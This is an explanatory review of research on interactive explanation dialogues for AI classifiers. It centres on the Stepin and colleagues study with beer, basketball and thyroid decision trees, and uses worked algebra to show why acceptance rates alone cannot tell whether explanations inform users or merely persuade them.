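# Do explanations change whether users accept an AI classifier's decision? Evidence from interactive explanation dialogues

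## What is an explanation dialogue, and what does accepting a decision mean?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of several classes. For example, it may classify a loan applicant as creditworthy or not, a patient by diagnosis, or a beer by style. People who have to act on such a decision, or are affected by it, often want to know the reasons for it, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for providing them. Many of these methods produce only a single explanation. In an explanation dialogue, the user asks about the decision, the system answers, and the exchange continues until the user accepts the decision, rejects it or stops.

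Explanation dialogues let users ask questions about a classifier's decision, in the hope that they will better judge when to accept it. Testing this requires care, because a user may accept a decision for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

Stepin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a beer classifier in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*. The classifier uses numerical values for a beer's colour, bitterness and strength to assign it to one of eight styles. In the sample dialogue, it classifies a beer as Blanche. The user asks why, and the system answers that the colour is pale and the bitterness low. The user asks what bitterness means and gets a dictionary definition. The user then asks why the beer is not a Stout, and the system answers, "It would be Stout if colour were black and bitterness were high." Asked what counts as high,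 it gives a range of 47 to 250 on the bitterness scale. When the user asks why the beer is not a Porter, the system answers that it would be if the colour were brown. The user asks for another explanation, and the system replies that the beer would be Porter if its colour were brown and its strength were "session", the weakest of four grades. The user then declares trust in the prediction, and the dialogue ends.

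The answer about pale colour and low bitterness is a factual explanation, which gives the features that led the classifier to its decision. The answers about Stout and Porter are counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to differ for the classifier to decide otherwise, ideally the smallest such change.

At the end of the sample dialogue, the user still doubts the decision after being told that a brown colour is enough to make the beer a Porter, but trusts it after being told that a brown colour and session strength together are enough. Taken literally, the second answer is a weaker claim that already follows from the first. The dialogue is only an illustration, but it shows a user moving from doubt to trust without learning anything more about the decision.

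### Acceptance, trust, satisfaction, understanding

Acceptance is the user's final choice to follow the classifier's decision, which an experimenter can record as yes or no. Accepting a wrong decision is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. If a dialogue helps, it should improve discrimination, which is how much more often a user accepts correct decisions than wrong ones.

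Trust is an attitude of readiness to depend on the system, and a person can have it before reading any explanation. Satisfaction is approval of the explanations themselves. Understanding means knowing how the classifier assigns a case to a class, and people usually show it by correctly predicting what the classifier will do.

These can easily occur separately. In another task of the same study, the classifier assigned a basketball player to a position, and Stepin and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the conversation had changed their belief in the prediction. One said it had not, because the system "had the numbers" and they had believed it all along, so their trust did not come from the explanations. Another knew nothing about basketball, found the explanations convincing and was happy to accept the prediction. A third credited the system with "a certain etos" but had not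 learned from it how the classifier works out its predictions.

An explanation can also be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the classifier reached its decision, whether or not the decision is right. Users' approval of an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026), a study from the University of Gothenburg, includes an explanation that was relevant and easy to follow but unfaithful. The researchers paired strangers in a chat. One partner, the operator, had charts showing how a simple statistical model had inferred the other's personality from their taste in music, and had to explain the result. When a respondent asked why the model put them so low on openness, the operator replied that the respondent did not prefer loud, high-energy music. The model had in fact registered a preference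 for that kind of music, and the operator had presumably misread a chart.

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the decision is correct. For example, a system can accurately report how its classifier reached a wrong decision. A user who asks "is that really how it decided?" needs different information from one who asks "is it right about this beer?"

### The rules of the exchange

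The beer dialogue follows a protocol, a set of rules for who may make which move and when. The system starts by stating its decision, and the two sides then take turns making one move each. Only the user may ask questions, and the system answers them. Directly after the decision, the user can ask why, accept the decision, or reject it. Explanation is thus optional, in line with the legal idea of a "right to explanation", which a person may choose not to exercise. The user can ask about other classes only after asking why.

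*A Proof of Concept on Dialogue Games for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* sets out the same protocol more plainly. The user can make six requests, and each has a positive reply for when the system can supply what the user wants and a negative reply for when it cannot. The reply determines what the user may ask next. The table leaves out accepting and rejecting because the user can do either at any point.

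| Request | What the user wants | Open after a positive reply | Open after a negative reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | the features behind the decision | why not, definition, numerical detail, alternative factual | why not |
| Why not | what would have to differ for another class | why not (a further class), definition, numerical detail, alternative counterfactual | why not (a further class), alternative factual |
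| Definition | the meaning of a feature, such as bitterness | everything except a plain "why" | the same |
| Numerical detail | the range behind a word, such as "high" | everything except a plain "why" | the same |
| Alternative factual | another account of the same decision | why not, definition, numerical detail, a further alternative | why not, definition, numerical detail |
| Alternative counterfactual | another way to reach the same other class | why not (a further class), definition, numerical detail, a further alternative | why not (a further class), definition, numerical detail |

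After a definition or a numerical detail, the user can ask for an alternative only to the explanation currently under discussion.

To avoid repetition, the system tracks which features it can still define, which words still have a range it can show, and which classes the user has not yet asked about. The user can request each definition and each range once per explanation. The user can also ask one "why not" question about each class, and then see as many alternatives as the classifier can supply.

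Once the dialogue moves on to a new class, the user cannot return to the previous explanation. This caused a problem for one participant, who had been discussing IPA, a bitter style, and asked about bitterness. The system gave the range for high bitterness because the IPA explanation used that term. The classification as Blanche rested on low bitterness, but the participant reported being unable to get that range at all. They had to decide whether to accept the classification without knowing what counted as low bitterness.

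The system also keeps two records of explanations. One holds every explanation it has given. The other drops an explanation when the user asks for an alternative to it. Stepin and colleagues call what remains in the second record at the end the explainee-preferred explanation, in contrast to the explainer-preferred explanation, which consists of the top-ranked factual explanation plus the top-ranked counterfactual for every other class. The term "preferred" overstates what the second record shows, because it includes every explanation the user didn't ask to replace, even those the user only skimmed.

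The protocol is also written as a context-free grammar, a list of rewriting rules like those linguists use to describe sentences. The top rule rewrites a dialogue as a claim, an explanation and a termination. The explanation part is either empty or one factual explanation followed by any number of counterfactual ones. A program can use the grammar to generate any legal dialogue and to check whether a transcript is legal.

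Lower down, the grammar specifies the actual sentences, including the two endings. The user accepts with "Okay, I trust your prediction", and the system replies "Thank you for your trust in me. Bye!" The user rejects with "I don't trust your prediction and you won't convince me", and the system replies "Sorry for my poor explanatory capacities. Bye!"

Each answer combines several judgements. Someone who thinks this decision is probably right, but would not rely on the system in general, can accept it only by expressing trust. If a user understands the explanation and concludes that the classifier got it wrong, they have to say that no argument could change their mind. The scripted apology attributes every rejection to poor explanation, even though the decision itself may be wrong. Stepin and colleagues did not vary the wording, so it is unknown how far it pushed people towards acceptance.

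The six requests also don't let users ask how reliable the classifier is. One participant wanted to know the probability of the prediction and how the system had calculated it. The paper's discussion lists questions a critical user might ask, starting with whether the prediction is correct, but the tested protocol has no move for them.

### Where the answers come from

The classifier in the beer study is a decision tree, which classifies a beer through a series of tests, such as whether its colour is below 19.5. Each path from the first test to a final class is a rule that assigns a style to any beer meeting its conditions. A beer follows only one path, and the system gives a factual explanation by listing the conditions on that path. Other paths may lead to the same class, but citing them would misdescribe the decision because the beer did not follow them. A system that uses a decision tree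 can therefore never grant a request for an alternative factual explanation.

Counterfactuals take a search. Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, in *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, introduced the method that the dialogue system uses. They call it XOR, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when two bits differ. It starts by listing every distinct condition in the tree. It then turns each rule into a binary vector, a row of ones and zeros with a one wherever the rule contains the condition. Next it compares the vector of the rule that fired with the vector of each rule leading to the class the user asked about. Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, write the distance as

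d(x, r) = (|x₁ − r₁| + |x₂ − r₂| + … + |xₙ − rₙ|) / n

For a tree, x is the vector of the rule that fired, r is the vector of a candidate rule, and n is the number of conditions. The distance is the share of positions in which x and r differ. The counterfactual comes from the rule with the smallest distance, with ties broken at random.

Finally, the system turns numbers into words. Each feature has a scale of terms, such as "low" and "high", and each term has a fixed range. For each term, the system measures how much its range overlaps with the interval in the chosen rule, then divides the length of that overlap by the total length the two cover together. It picks the term with the highest score and uses a template to produce the sentence.

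An invented case with three rules shows the whole procedure. Suppose a bank's tree looks at monthly income and at savings, both in euros.

| Rule | Income under 2,000 | Income 2,000 or more | Savings under 5,000 | Savings 5,000 or more | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | approve |

An applicant earns 1,990 a month and has 200 in savings, so rule A applies and the classifier rejects the application. The applicant asks why it was not approved. Rule A differs from rule B in two of four positions, a distance of 0.5, and from rule C in three, a distance of 0.75. Rule B is nearer, so the answer is based on it. Its savings condition covers the interval from 5,000 to the top of the scale, say 20,000. If "low" savings run from 0 to 6,000 and "high" savings from 6,000 to 20,000, the interval overlaps "high" by 14,000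 out of a joint span of 15,000, a score of 0.93. It overlaps "low" by 1,000 out of 20,000, a score of 0.05. "High" has the better score, so the applicant is told that the application would succeed if savings were high.

That answer is true of the tree, but it is poor advice. The applicant would need another 4,800 in savings to follow it, when ten euros more a month would have been enough. The distance measure counts conditions but ignores how far the applicant is from meeting them. An applicant who accepts the first answer doesn't learn about the ten euros, because rule C is given only in response to a request for an alternative counterfactual. The wording is also misleading, though less so, because "high" begins at 6,000 on the bank's scale while rule B requires only 5,000. Asking for numerical detail helps here, since in the beer study it brought up both the range of the word and the interval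 in the classifier's rule.

Translating a decision path into words can even make the explanation false. Stepin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a beer with a colour value of 28. It is brown on the brewers' scale, where "brown" runs from 19 to 29 and "black" from 29 to 45. The tree classifies it as a Belgian Strong Ale by a path that requires a colour of at least 25. The interval from 25 to 45 overlaps "black" by 16 out of a joint span of 20 and "brown" by only 4 out of 26, so "black" is chosen as the closer match. The user is then told that the beer is a Belgian Strong Ale because its colour is black. The path and the decision are both correct in this example, but a user who saw that the beer was brown might reject the decision because of the false explanation.

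The shape of the tree also limits how much there is to talk about. Stepin and colleagues tried three tree-growing algorithms and chose RandomTree because it alone produced at least two paths to nearly every class and so could offer alternatives. In the resulting beer tree, four paths lead to Porter and eight to IPA. In the tree for a third task, thyroid disease, 220 paths lead to "no hypothyroid".

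### Other ways to build the conversation

The beer protocol's designers drew up the requests from the literature, modelling them on a taxonomy of moves in companies' earnings calls, and only then checked whether people used them. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) instead began by collecting 398 explanation dialogues from six kinds of source, including journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question-and-answer threads on Reddit and supreme court transcripts. They labelled each piece of text by its function ("why question", "explanation", "counter-argument" and so on), grouped the labels, and derived a protocol from the sequences they found.

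Unlike the beer dialogue, the resulting protocol embeds an argumentation dialogue inside the explanation dialogue, where either side can make a claim or concede. It does this because people who receive an explanation often dispute it, argue for a while, and then go back to asking questions. Such arguments were common in most of the conversations between humans and nearly absent from those with chatbots. It is unclear from the transcripts whether people didn't want to argue with a chatbot or had found it pointless.

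To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer, with an assistant that predicted the opponent's plans and explained its predictions in a chat window. Unknown to the players, a human was writing the assistant's messages. Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. This somewhat overstates how well the protocol works, because the hidden writer was following its rules and only the player could break them. Unlike the beer system, the assistant could accept a user's objection and change its prediction. In one dialogue, it had named a route that the opponent would extend, and the player objected, "No. He is going to El Paso." The assistant agreed that the opponent's gaze had now moved to El Paso and revised its prediction.

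Neither protocol includes a check of whether the user has understood. An older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton has a separate stage for examining whether an explanation has succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, and in their protocol it is enough for the person to affirm the explanation.

Other systems let users type whatever they like. *InterroLang*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, extends TalkToModel, an earlier system for tabular data, to text classifiers for tasks such as flagging offensive tweets. A language model translates the typed question into one of a fixed set of operations, a second component runs the operation, and the system puts the result into a reply. One operation computes feature importance, a score for how much each part of the input pushed the classifier towards or away from its decision. Others produce counterfactuals, look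 up similar examples, report how often the classifier errs, or write a justification in prose.

Letting users type their own questions introduces a new kind of error, in which the system answers a question the user did not ask. On questions from the study's own participants, the best translation method picked exactly the right operation 79 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the task. These figures are from 2023 and from language models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a system built today would be.

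The more lasting contribution of InterroLang, by Feldhus and colleagues, is that it measures satisfaction and understanding separately. When participants rated the replies for satisfaction, about 65 percent of ratings for the free-prose justifications were positive, against 22 percent for counterfactuals. Yet a separate language model writes those justifications from the text and the classifier's label, without any information about the classifier's internal workings, so a satisfied user may simply have read a plausible story. To measure understanding, the researchers hid the classifier's label and asked participants to predict it. Participants did this more reliably after a dialogue than after a one-off explanation, but a justification for calling a tweet offensive, such as "the text includes multiple insults", nearly gives the label away. Predicting the classifier's decision is also different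 from knowing whether that decision is right.

*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* also criticizes existing systems because their dialogue abilities mostly reflect what designers assumed people would need. In the paper's 35 conversations between humans, explainers often backed a prediction with a general rule connecting the evidence to the conclusion. They also pointed out when a question rested on a false assumption. The paper finds that earlier work paid little attention to either habit. Both would be useful to someone judging a decision, since the user can compare a general rule with their own knowledge of the world.

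### Informing or persuading

In 1995 Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types: persuasion, inquiry, negotiation, information-seeking, deliberation and quarrel. Walton defines each type by its initial situation, the participants' goals and the aim of the dialogue as a whole, and notes that these are normative models which real conversations need not match exactly. An information-seeking dialogue begins because one party lacks information that the other has, and its aim is to pass that information on. A persuasion dialogue begins with a conflict of opinions. Each party tries to prove its own thesis, while the aim of the dialogue as a whole is to resolve the conflict or at least clarify it. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance* treats the speakers' individual goals as subordinate to that shared aim, so a persuasion dialogue succeeds when either side concedes.

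Stepin and colleagues class the beer dialogue as information-seeking. This fits how it starts, since participants knew nothing about the classifier or its data and asked questions about its decision on one beer, whose numbers they had. But Stepin and colleagues also describe the system's replies as arguments for its own claim and the user's requests as attacks on that claim. They adopt the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that an explanation is an argument showing that the thing to be explained was to be expected. On this view, a request for another explanation is an objection, and the next counterfactual is a rebuttal. The rejecting user's scripted line about not being convinced also belongs to a persuasion dialogue.

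This persuasion is one-sided, though. The user cannot put forward a rival thesis or a new fact, such as how the beer tastes. Stepin and colleagues hold that the data behind a decision cannot be open to attack, so they add a layer of worded explanations that the user can dispute. The user can challenge one explanation after another, but the decision does not change. The system cannot withdraw it either. It can only state the decision, answer the user, say that it has no answer, or say goodbye.

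The difference between informing users and merely persuading them hardly matters when the classifier is right, because both informed and persuaded users will accept its decision. They should respond differently when it is wrong, since informed users then have reason to reject the decision, even though every answer the system can give still supports it.

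## What did users decide after questioning a classifier that was always right?

Stepin and colleagues tried out their protocol in an online study with their basketball, beer and thyroid classifiers. Participants, who knew nothing about the data beforehand, chose one of these subjects. They saw one case's measurements and the classifier's decision, then questioned the system until they were ready to accept or reject the decision.

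Everyone who chose the same subject got the same case. The classifier had decided all three cases correctly, but the researchers did not tell participants so. They had no comparison group that judged the same decisions without a dialogue. They also did not ask participants for a verdict before the questioning began, so the data show only each person's final verdict.

| Subject | Decision | Other possible classes | Answer to "why?" |
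|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | point guard | 4 | rebounds are low and assists are high |
| Beer | Blanche | 7 | colour is pale, bitterness is low and strength is session |
| Thyroid | secondary hypothyroid | 3 | thyroid-stimulating hormone is medium, triiodothyronine is medium and total thyroxine is low |

Participants could check some of this. The beer had a colour value of 2, and anyone who asked about "pale" could learn that it covers values from 0 to 3, so the stated reason fitted the case. But the system could only describe its own rules, so participants who didn't know beer had to trust that a pale, mild beer with those values really is a Blanche.

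### How many accepted

The study produced 60 dialogues, of which 14 were about basketball, 37 about beer and 9 about thyroid disease. The median dialogue had 13 moves, counting both sides, and lasted just over four and a half minutes. Participants asked for explanations in 57 dialogues, making 331 requests in total. They then accepted the decision in 49 of those 57 dialogues (86 percent).

| Subject | Asked for an explanation | Then accepted | Share | 95% confidence interval | Asked for nothing and accepted |
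|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 12 of 14 | 11 of 12 | 92% | 62–100% | 2 of 2 |
| Beer | 36 of 37 | 33 of 36 | 92% | 78–98% | 1 of 1 |
| Thyroid | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 21–86% | none |
| All | 57 of 60 | 49 of 57 | 86% | 74–94% | 3 of 3 |

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying acceptance rates reasonably compatible with a count. The intervals here come from the exact binomial method, which suits small samples.

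All three participants who asked for no explanation accepted the classifier's decision, compared with 86 percent of the 57 who did ask. Three people are too few to show that explanations made participants slightly more sceptical. The interval for three out of three runs from 29 to 100 percent and contains the whole interval for the other 57. Since 52 of the 60 dialogues ended in acceptance, three dialogues drawn at random would all be acceptances about 65 percent of the time. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the comparison would still be unfair because participants chose whether to ask. Those who skipped the explanation may already have believed the classifier, or may just have wanted to finish.

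Since every decision was right, all eight rejections were cases of mistaken under-reliance. So the dialogue did not prevent under-reliance altogether. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether it made such mistakes more or less common.

It is also unclear how many people took part. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* says that one person could play several subjects and that it uses "participants" to mean transcripts, but its appendix says that 60 people participated. If some people appear more than once, the dialogues are not independent, and the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

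Of the 52 user records with personal details, 45 list a master's degree or a doctorate, and 30 come from students. It is unclear how people with less education would have handled the same menu of requests.

### The last reply before the decision

The researchers logged every move with its time and used process mining, a set of techniques for finding common paths through such logs, to see which reply came just before each decision. On this basis, the journal paper calls some replies the "most decisive". It reports that participants mainly accepted straight after a counterfactual explanation, either a first one or an alternative. The totals below combine the three subjects.

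| System's last reply | Requests of this kind | Then accepted | Then rejected | Share of requests that ended the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual explanation | 57 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 76 | 14 | 0 | 18% |
| Alternative counterfactual | 37, including the row below | 13 | 4 | 51%, including the row below |
| No alternative available | | 2 | 0 | |
| Numerical detail | 99 | 12 | 3 | 15% |
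| Definition | 62 | 7 | 1 | 13% |
| All | 331 | 49 | 8 | 17% |

Counterfactuals of both kinds were the last reply before 27 of the 49 acceptances. But a reply that people request often will often come last, whatever its effect on their opinion. Dividing by the number of requests corrects for this and shrinks most of the differences. Overall, 17 percent of requests were final, compared with 18 percent for first counterfactuals, 15 percent for numerical details and 13 percent for definitions.

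Only two kinds of reply stand out, and the order of the conversation can explain both. The factual explanation was almost never last because participants had to go through it to reach the other questions. Half the dialogues that could have continued after an alternative counterfactual ended there, but participants could request one only after asking "why" and "why not", when they had less left to ask. People also request an alternative when they are dissatisfied with the first answer, or at least want to see more, so those who reached this stage were a selected group.

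Participants' decisions after an alternative counterfactual also depended heavily on the subject. In the basketball dialogues, five participants accepted the classifier's decision immediately after receiving one, and nobody rejected it. In the thyroid dialogues, participants requested three alternatives, and a rejection immediately followed each. With outcomes this different, it is hard to conclude that alternative counterfactuals are persuasive in themselves.

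Two beer participants accepted the classifier's decision just after the system told them it had no further alternative. The request counts suggest that one had asked for a second explanation for Belgian Strong Ale, which the tree reaches by a single path, and the other for a third explanation for Lager, which it reaches by two. The system apologized but gave no reason to think that the beer was a Blanche. Perhaps the participants took the lack of further alternatives as a sign that the classifier was right, or perhaps they had run out of things to ask.

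A participant may also have decided long before the last reply. The log still records a last reply for the basketball participant who believed the system from the start because it "had the numbers". To find out which answers change people's minds, researchers would have to record opinions after each answer, or randomly withhold certain answers from some participants. The journal paper proposes future experiments similar to the second option, which would disable particular requests to estimate their effect.

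The conference paper by Stepin and colleagues and the journal paper describe the same dialogues but give different percentages for the last reply. The conference paper reports that 38.46 percent of basketball participants accepted after receiving an alternative counterfactual, while the journal paper reports 45.46 percent. Both count five people, but the journal paper divides by the 11 who accepted after an explanation, and the conference paper evidently divides by 13, adding the two who accepted without asking for one. Similarly, the ten beer participants who accepted right after a counterfactual are 29.41 percent of 34 accepters in the conference paper and 30.30 percent of 33 in the journal paper. Both papers give 40 percent for thyroid disease, two out of five, because nobody in that group skipped the explanation.

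The conference paper's wording is more misleading because it describes the figures as percentages "of the participants", although the denominators leave out everyone who rejected the classifier's decision. As a share of all participants in each subject, the three figures would be 36, 27 and 22 percent.

The journal paper's appendix also says that only five of the twelve basketball participants who wanted an explanation asked for counterfactuals. This must be another error, because eight of the twelve accepted the classifier's decision immediately after receiving a counterfactual. It doesn't affect the acceptance counts, but it is a reason to rebuild the totals from the separate figures, as in the table above.

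### Acceptance and accuracy

Participants accepted the least accurate classifier most readily. The researchers measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this so that each tenth served as the test set once.

| Classifier | Cases in the data | Accuracy | Accepted, including those who asked for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
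| Basketball | 50 | 54.0% | 13 of 14 |
| Beer | 400 | 93.5% | 34 of 37 |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 95.3% | 5 of 9 |

The basketball classifier got 23 of its 50 players wrong, which is good reason to hesitate over any single decision it made. Only one participant in 14 rejected its decision, and those who accepted happened to be right. But the system never showed participants these figures and the protocol gave them no way to ask, so they did not base their choices on how reliable the classifier was.

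The tree's 95 percent accuracy on the thyroid data is only about three points higher than a program would get by predicting that no patient has hypothyroidism. The *hypothyroid* dataset in OpenML, a public repository, matches the study's thyroid data in its size and its four classes. Of its 3,772 patients, 3,481 have no hypothyroidism, so that program would be right 92.3 percent of the time.

Secondary hypothyroidism, in which the thyroid is underactive because of a fault elsewhere in the body, is by far the rarest class. Only two patients in the data have it, and the participants' case was one of this kind. Misclassifying both patients would lower the overall accuracy by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. The 95 percent accuracy is therefore almost no guide to how reliable this particular diagnosis is, and it was not unreasonable for a participant to be wary of it.

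The explanation itself may also have made people less willing to accept the decision. It described the patient's level of triiodothyronine, a thyroid hormone, as "medium". The value was 1.2, but on the study's own scale "low" runs from 0.05 to 3.56, where "medium" begins. This mismatch probably arose when numbers were converted into words, the same step that can cause a brown beer to be described as black. The basketball and beer explanations have no such mismatch. A participant who asked what "medium" meant could have discovered that the stated reason did not apply to the patient.

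Nobody knows whether any of the four people who rejected noticed this. One of them rejected right after receiving a numerical detail, but the paper does not report which detail. The protocol would also have pushed anyone who noticed towards rejecting the diagnosis along with the explanation, because it defines rejection as turning down one or more explanations "and therefore" the prediction. Participants had no way to record that they found the diagnosis plausible but the explanation wrong.

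Other differences between the subjects could explain the gap just as well. People may be more careful about a diagnosis than about a beer. The hormone names were probably unfamiliar, and one thyroid participant wrote that the system should explain what "hypothyroid" means. Participants also picked their own subject, so those who chose thyroid disease may already have differed from the rest. Thyroid participants made about three requests per dialogue, compared with six or seven in the beer dialogues, which could mean that they gave up early.

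The difference could also be due to chance. If the subject of the dialogue made no difference, at least four of the eight rejections would still fall among the nine thyroid dialogues about 1.6 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that the 57 dialogues came from different people, which is doubtful, and that the comparison was planned in advance, which nothing in the study suggests. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the 1.6 percent alone would indicate. With only nine thyroid dialogues, a couple of decisions also change the acceptance rate considerably. If two of the four rejections had been acceptances, the rate would have been 78 percent.

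With one case per subject, adding participants would give a more precise estimate of how often users accept that one beer as a Blanche. But users might react quite differently to a beer near the border between two styles, or to one with a longer explanation.

### What participants wrote

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the conversation had changed their initial belief or disbelief in the prediction, and why. Of the seventeen who answered, four said yes, six said no or "not really", and seven gave no direct answer, mostly commenting on how convincing or clear the system had been. The published comments do not show who accepted the prediction and who rejected it, so they cannot be used to explain individual decisions, but they give some idea of what acceptance meant to people.

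Several participants needed little to accept the classifier's decision. One accepted the basketball prediction without knowing the game. Another, who was shown a beer prediction, reported having "no experience or grounds on which to doubt what I was being told", and added that the exchange seemed to be about technical specifications rather than beliefs. That description is fair, because the system supplied the decision, the reasons, the definitions and the ranges, and the participant had only a few numbers to check them against.

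One user who changed their mind wrote that seeing what the other styles would require "made me accept that this prediction must be correct". Counterfactuals can't establish that, because they don't show whether the decision tree's boundaries are in the right places.

Another participant saw an unfamiliar word at the start and thought it was a malfunction. By the end they had changed their mind, apparently because the word turned out to be a real term. The dialogue seems to have helped by removing a bad reason for doubt. This is the only one of the seventeen answers in which a participant described a specific doubt and suggested how it was resolved.

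None of the seventeen describes checking the decision against anything outside the conversation, but some participants wanted better ways to judge it. When the researchers asked which requests they would add, the beer participant who asked about the probability of the prediction also wanted to know the accuracy of the measurement tool. A thyroid participant wanted to see the second most probable diagnosis, as a doctor would when weighing several possible diseases. Another person was curious about the classifier's other predictions for beer, which would have shown how it behaves on more than one case.

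### A test of the protocol

The researchers call this an exploratory user study and a pilot, meant to validate the protocol, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed experiment on reliance. They wanted to know whether people would use the requests on their list. Rarely used requests might be removed, and comments would point to missing ones. Whether the classifier is right matters little for that purpose.

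Participants in the study used all five requests that a decision tree can support. They asked for numerical details most often, and in the beer dialogues 31 of 36 participants asked for a detail or a definition before their first counterfactual. People who don't know a subject evidently need the vocabulary before they can get much from an explanation. The comments also revealed gaps, such as having no way to return to an earlier explanation.

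The researchers put more weight on the demand for alternatives. Participants asked for a second counterfactual after 33 of the 76 first ones, and in the journal paper the researchers take this as confirmation that the explanation the system ranks highest may not be the one that suits the user. That is plausible, but participants were choosing from predefined options, and some may have clicked on "another explanation" to see what would happen. One who did so reported learning nothing new from the answer. The journal paper's claim that the results prove the requests "indispensable" also goes too far, because the fact that people used an option does not show that they would have managed worse without it.

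The paper's discussion shows that the researchers saw what the protocol left out. Drawing on the comments, they list six critical questions, a term from argumentation theory for questions that test whether an argument holds. Three concern the prediction:

- Is it correct?
- What are the accuracy, precision, recall and F-score of the system that made it?
- How did anyone calculate those figures?

Precision is the share of cases assigned to a class that really belong there, recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier finds, and the F-score combines the two. The other three questions concern the explanation: what data justify the word used for a feature, whether that word is consistently defined over its numerical range, and whether the source of a feature's definition is credible.

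An answer to the second of these questions would have told participants in the study's basketball case that the classifier was wrong almost half the time. The questions about words and ranges apply directly to the thyroid explanation, which called a hormone level "medium". Users most need an answer to the first question, which the system is least able to answer.

In the thyroid case, even a truthful answer of 95 percent accuracy would have encouraged trust in a diagnosis that the data barely cover. The paper's precision and recall would not have helped. Reported recall equals accuracy for all three classifiers, as happens when recall is averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, and two patients in 3,772 barely affect such an average. A participant would have needed the figures for secondary hypothyroidism alone, and a warning that they were based on two people.

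*Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Stepin, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the dialogue study, argues for such dialogues on the grounds that users who cannot question an explanation may come to mistrust a prediction even when it is correct. Correct decisions are suitable for testing this claim about under-reliance, but the study had no comparison group that saw the same three decisions and could not ask questions. If the rejection rate in such a group were clearly above 14 percent, that would be some evidence that the dialogue prevented mistaken rejections.

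## Why does acceptance of correct decisions not show that explanations helped?

The beer study included only correct decisions, so even with a comparison group, it could have shown only whether the dialogue makes users more likely to accept correct decisions. The dialogue might also make them more likely to accept wrong ones.

A little algebra shows what is missing. Let p be the share of the classifier's decisions that are right, H the rate at which users accept right decisions, and F the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then

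acceptance = pH + (1 − p)F

In a task with two classes, such as creditworthy or not, rejecting the decision means choosing the other class. A user who rejects a wrong decision therefore ends up with the right answer, and the share of cases the user gets right is

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

When users accept a larger share of the classifier's wrong decisions (F), their acceptance rate rises and their accuracy falls. But if the classifier is always right (p = 1), there are no wrong decisions to accept, so acceptance and accuracy both equal H, the share of correct decisions that users accept.

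In a hypothetical example, a bank's classifier decides 100 loan applications, 70 of them correctly. Without explanations, users accept 80 percent of the correct decisions and 60 percent of the wrong ones. The bank then tests a persuasive set of explanations and an informative set on different users. Both sets raise acceptance of correct decisions to 90 percent, but the persuasive set raises acceptance of wrong decisions to 80 percent, while the informative set lowers it to 50 percent.

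| | H | F | Acceptance | Accuracy | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Persuasive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Informative | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The persuasive explanations lead users to accept seven more right decisions and six more wrong ones. Acceptance therefore rises by 13 points but accuracy by only one, and discrimination, measured here as H minus F, falls by half.

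Researchers who tested only correct decisions would see H rise from 80 to 90 percent with either set and report the same ten-point improvement for both. Including wrong decisions but reporting only overall acceptance would be worse, because the persuasive set would look better, with 87 percent acceptance against 78 percent for the other.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out how little an acceptance rate says about accuracy. If a classifier is right two thirds of the time and users accept two thirds of its decisions, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3 percent, if they reject only right decisions, to 100 percent, if they reject only wrong ones. At 90 percent acceptance the same reasoning gives a range of 56.7 to 76.7 percent. (The paper prints 43.3 to 77.7, which doesn't follow from its own definitions.)

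Researchers met this problem earlier in recommender systems, which suggest books or films. In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney distinguished explanations that promote an item, by making people want it, from explanations that serve satisfaction, by helping people judge how much they will like it. They asked people to rate a book after seeing only the explanation for recommending it, and again after they had tried the book or at least read about it. The two ratings should be close if the explanation is good, but the first will be too high if the explanation only promotes the book. Researchers who collected only the first rating would therefore have counted explanations that oversold the book as successful.

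### When more acceptance pays

If explanations change H by ΔH and F by ΔF, accuracy changes by pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF. More acceptance therefore improves accuracy when

pΔH > (1 − p)ΔF

When the classifier is right 70 percent of the time, the persuasive explanations raise users' accuracy slightly, because the gain from accepting more correct decisions (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07) exceeds the loss from accepting more wrong ones (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The gain and loss are equal when the classifier is right two thirds of the time. With a classifier that is right 60 percent of the time, the same explanations would lower users' accuracy from 64 to 62 percent. With one that is right 95 percent of the time, they would raise it from 78 to 86.5 percent. Explanations that increase acceptance of correct decisions (H) and wrong decisions (F) by the same amount improve users' accuracy whenever the classifier is right more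 than half the time.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong decision does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the right-hand side must be multiplied by k. In the loan example, the persuasive explanations do more harm than good once k exceeds about 1.17.

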